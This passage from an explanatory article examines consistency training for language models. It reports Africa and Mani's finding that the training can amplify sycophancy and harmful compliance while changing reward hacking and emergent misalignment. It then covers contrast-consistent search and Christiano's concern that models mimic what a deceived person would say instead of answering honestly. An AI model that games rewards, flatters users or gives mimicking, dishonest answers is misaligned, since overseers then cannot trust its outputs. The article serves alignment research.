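The effect also depended on instruction tuning. The response-generating methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but hardly changed it in Meta's instruction-tuned version.

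A method can also reduce the fault it targets while making another worse. In 489 of 494 runs, consistency training raised the models' scores on StrongREJECT, a test of how far a model complies with harmful requests, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113. Higher scores mean more harmful compliance, as the main text correctly notes, although one passage in the appendix treats the increase as an improvement.

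### When selection amplifies a fault

Several of these methods generate a few responses and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani derive a condition under which this makes a fault more common. Let η(s) be the probability that a response with score s is faulty, and suppose that the k responses to a prompt are independent. If η never decreases as the score rises, the selected response is at least as likely to be faulty as a random response, and that probability never falls as k increases. If η never increases with the score, selection has the opposite effect.

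The proof compares the best of k scores with a single score. The best score is below a threshold t only if all k scores are, so

P(best score ≤ t) = P(one score ≤ t)ᵏ.

The right-hand side is never larger than P(one score ≤ t), so selection shifts the scores upwards. If faults are more common at higher scores, selection also raises the fault rate.

For a model that gives faulty responses 30% of the time, the extreme cases are:

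| Relation between score and fault | One response | Best of three | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty responses always score higher | 30% | 65.7% | 94.2% |
| No relation | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Faulty responses always score lower | 30% | 2.7% | 0.007% |

In the first row, the best of three is free of the fault only if all three responses are, which has probability 0.7³ = 34.3%. In the last row, the best of three is faulty only if all three are, which has probability 0.3³ = 2.7%. If the model learned to reproduce the selected responses exactly, a second round of best-of-three selection would raise the first row's fault rate from 65.7% to 96%.

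Scores were only weakly related to faults in most experiments. The fault rate usually varied by less than 10 percentage points between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring responses. With so little variation, choosing the best of three independent responses changes the fault rate by less than 4 points, whatever the shape of η. Some of the measured changes were several times larger, so selection cannot fully explain them.

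Africa and Mani therefore tested the methods with fewer candidates on reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B. Self-rewarding reduced the fault by 22.0% with one candidate, by 11.9% with two and not at all with eight. Self-confidence reduced it by 17.1% with one candidate and by 19.5% with four, its best result. They also fine-tuned four models on a single response per prompt, generated by always taking the most likely next token. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as with the more elaborate methods.

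They conclude that the main cause is a shift in the distribution of responses. The generated labels differ as a group from the faulty model's usual output, and fine-tuning moves the model towards those labels. They add that a complete causal account is still missing.

Selecting or revising responses does seem to affect sycophancy. Training on single responses lowered it by 0.7 points on average, while four of the five response-generating methods raised it by 4.2 to 7.8 points. The evidence is not strong, because only multi-view consistency differed significantly in a direct comparison, and most of these methods also sampled their responses more randomly. Choosing responses with an independently trained reward model did not help either, as sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average increase was only 1.5 points.

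Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens faults that stay the same when the prompt or sampling procedure changes, and weakens those that vary. Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user, is a simple strategy that works everywhere, whereas each reward hack depends on a particular test. As support, they report that the labels an 8-billion-weight model and a 70-billion-weight model produced for the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this comparison is between two models, while the hypothesis is about how one model behaves under different conditions. They propose that the reversal in large models occurs because these carry out reward hacks more coherently, but they have not tested this. To predict an outcome from the hypothesis, a developer would have to measure how stable the fault is before training.

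### A statement and its negation

Researchers have also used consistency to find out what a language model believes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a small classifier on a model's internal activations without any labels. The method turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one that answers yes and one that answers no. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the classifier gives to these statements, the loss is

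(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is a symmetry penalty. Negating a statement should change its probability from p to 1 − p, so the two probabilities should add up to one. A classifier could satisfy this by always answering 0.5, so the method needs the second term, as *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) explains. The second term is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5.

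Burns and colleagues argued that few other features inside a language model are likely to have the same consistency as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that arbitrary features can have it. We can see why by taking any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal. If it does, let the classifier give the "yes" statement a probability of 1 and the "no" statement a probability of 0. If it does not, reverse the two values:

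| Question | Correct answer | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Are cats reptiles? | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is as low as it can be even though the classifier detects only animals. Many solutions therefore satisfy the symmetry, and the implicit bias determines which one training finds.

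The proof does not establish which feature training will find in a real model, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In some settings, unsupervised methods, including contrast-consistent search, produced classifiers that predicted another prominent feature of the activations instead of knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes how this can happen. Contrast-consistent search first removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, their wording, but the next most prominent need not be knowledge.

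A perfect truth classifier has the same loss as one that gets every answer backwards, because swapping 0 and 1 leaves both terms at zero. One labelled question is enough to choose between these two. To rule out the animal detector, we need labelled questions on which it differs from the truth, such as the second and third in the table.

Farquhar and colleagues expect that future unsupervised methods will also have difficulty separating a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates. A consistent character's beliefs also satisfy the negation rule, even when they are false.

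### Honest answers and predicted human answers

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a similar ambiguity in models trained on questions that people have answered. The developer wants the model to give answers based on what it has learned about the world, but a model that predicts what a person would say fits the training data just as well if the people were right. The two models' answers differ when people are mistaken or deceived, which is when an honest answer would be most useful.

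*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of work with Christiano, describes an honest version and a mimicking version that have the same internal model of the world, draw the same conclusions from it, and differ only in the last step. The honest version translates the question into the terms of the world model and translates the conclusion back into language. The mimicking version looks up what the world model implies a person would answer. This is probably simpler because it does not require a separate account of what words mean, so a training procedure biased towards simplicity may favour it.

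To correct this bias with a symmetry, we need a transformation that changes what people would say without changing what is true. Changing the person who gives the answer might work. Suppose a thief has replaced a ring in a safe with a copy, and the model has evidence of this. We ask the model whether the original ring is still there, and mention that either a guard with a camera or a jeweller with a microscope will check the answer. The truth does not depend on who checks, but the guard would say yes and the jeweller would say no. Rewording or negating the question would not work, because a consistent person passes both tests.

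| What the model reports | Same answer if we reword the question | Same answer for guard and jeweller | Correct if the copy also fools the jeweller |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it has worked out about the ring | yes | yes | yes |
| What the named person would say | yes | no | no |
| What the jeweller would say, whoever we name | yes | yes | no |

Requiring the same answer whichever person is named excludes the second model but not the third. A better-equipped expert would catch some of the remaining errors, but a model could then predict that expert's answers instead. If no available person can detect the deception, the orbit contains no correct label, and invariance cannot supply one.

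Christiano's own proposal also used an agreement condition. The model has two outputs, one meant for the honest answer and one for the predicted human answer, and is trained on the assumption that they agree on carefully chosen data. Christiano hoped that agreement would restrict the model's picture of how people talk, and so save enough complexity to offset that of the honest translation. For example, suppose the honest translation takes 10,000 bits to describe and the lookup takes 1,000. A model with both outputs needs 11,000 bits for them, so its description is as short as that of the lookup alone only if the condition saves 10,000 bits. This requires the condition to rule out all but a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the possible pictures, weighted by their prior probability.

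*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* describes many ways for unintended models to exploit such a condition. Nothing forces the two outputs to have their intended meanings, so a model can use the agreement between them to reduce complexity elsewhere and still give the mimicking answer. A revised version requires agreement only on questions that the person ought to understand, but a representation of a person who understands nothing easily satisfies it. Such a representation would not fit the training answers, but it meets the condition with so little complexity that the condition no longer offsets the added complexity of answering honestly. The post calls this problem "humans with rocks for brains" and describes it as basically fatal to that version of the approach.

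### The case for optimising consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues argue in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) that developers should train for consistency much more widely. They think sycophancy, the reversal curse and contradictory factual answers persist because standard training scores each response separately. A developer can often state how two responses should be related without knowing the correct answer to either, and a language model can check whether the relation holds. They therefore propose a training objective with an added term that scores groups of responses together.

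Most of the evidence above is compatible with this proposal. Pres and colleagues do not claim that models should be perfectly consistent, and they acknowledge that consistency training can amplify sycophancy and that a model could satisfy a consistency measure by giving empty or overcautious responses. They recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far the model can move from its original behaviour. Africa and Mani, by contrast, applied consistency training without a separate loss on correct answers.

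One of the objectives in *Position* shows why the ordinary training matters. It moves the model towards the closest distribution of responses that satisfies the consistency constraint. If the constraint is that two versions of a question must always get the same answer, this amounts to drawing an answer to each version independently and keeping only the pairs that agree. With two possible answers, the outcome depends on how confident the model is in each version:

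| Correct on the clean prompt | Correct with a misleading cue | Both correct | Both wrong | Correct after enforcing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 18% | 8% | 69% |
| 60% | 5% | 3% | 38% | 7% |

In the second row, the model was usually right without the cue, but the closest consistent model is almost always wrong. Training on correct answers could prevent this if it covers questions of this kind. An outside signal is not enough unless it penalises the fault, which may be why the independent reward model in Africa and Mani's experiments failed to reduce sycophancy.

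Pres and colleagues also argue that relations between answers are easier to specify than the answers themselves. That is true for rewordings and irrelevant opinions, but for honest answers it is hard to find a relation that excludes every kind of mimicry.

### Checks before and after training

Measures of consistency can hide an entrenched fault. For example, the biased reasoning rate, which measures how far a suggestion shifts the answer, falls to zero if training removes that influence, but also if the model starts to give the wrong answer without a suggestion:

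| Model | Wrong answer without the suggestion | Wrong answer with the suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Corrected | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Entrenched | 30% | 30% | 0 |

The following checks can tell these outcomes apart:

1. **Measure the fault rate before and after training.** Use the same prompts both times, with and without the cue, and start with the clean responses that will serve as targets. Repeat the training with different random seeds. If training has no real effect and rises and falls are equally likely, five runs will all move in the same direction about 6% of the time, and six runs about 3% of the time.

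2. **Score correctness as well as agreement.** Count how often both answers in a pair are right, how often both are wrong and how often they differ. An increase in the number of pairs with two wrong answers is a direct sign of entrenchment. Include cases where the output should change, such as a user who provides good evidence.

3. **Keep a set of labelled anchor examples out of training.** Label them independently of the model and its judge. Some of the examples should be cases where the wanted solution and the suspected unwanted one give different answers, since the others can't separate them. To estimate the overall fault rate, also draw a random sample from the inputs that the model will receive. If 300 random examples contain no faults, the rate is probably below 1%, with 95% confidence.

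4. **Test transformations that training did not use.** For a language model, these could be cues with new wording, in new positions or in combination. If the model is consistent only on the trained transformations, it has probably learned to recognise them.

5. **Look for signs of collapse.** Compare general ability, refusals and the variety of responses with those of the original model. If the method matches activations, also measure the distance between activations on unrelated questions. Suppose training halves the distance between two versions of the same question. If it also halves the distance between different questions, the model has only compressed everything and has become no more invariant relative to its other distinctions.

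6. **Test for other faults, at the size that users will get.** Include harmful requests even if the training concerned only factual questions. A control model trained on its own responses without the consistency step will show how much of any change comes from the symmetry.

If the fault is already common in the clean responses, the developer should correct it before training for consistency. Africa and Mani recommend doing this with supervised training or reinforcement learning from human feedback, particularly for stable faults such as sycophancy. They also advise developers to test for new failures after consistency training, even if the model passed the same tests beforehand.
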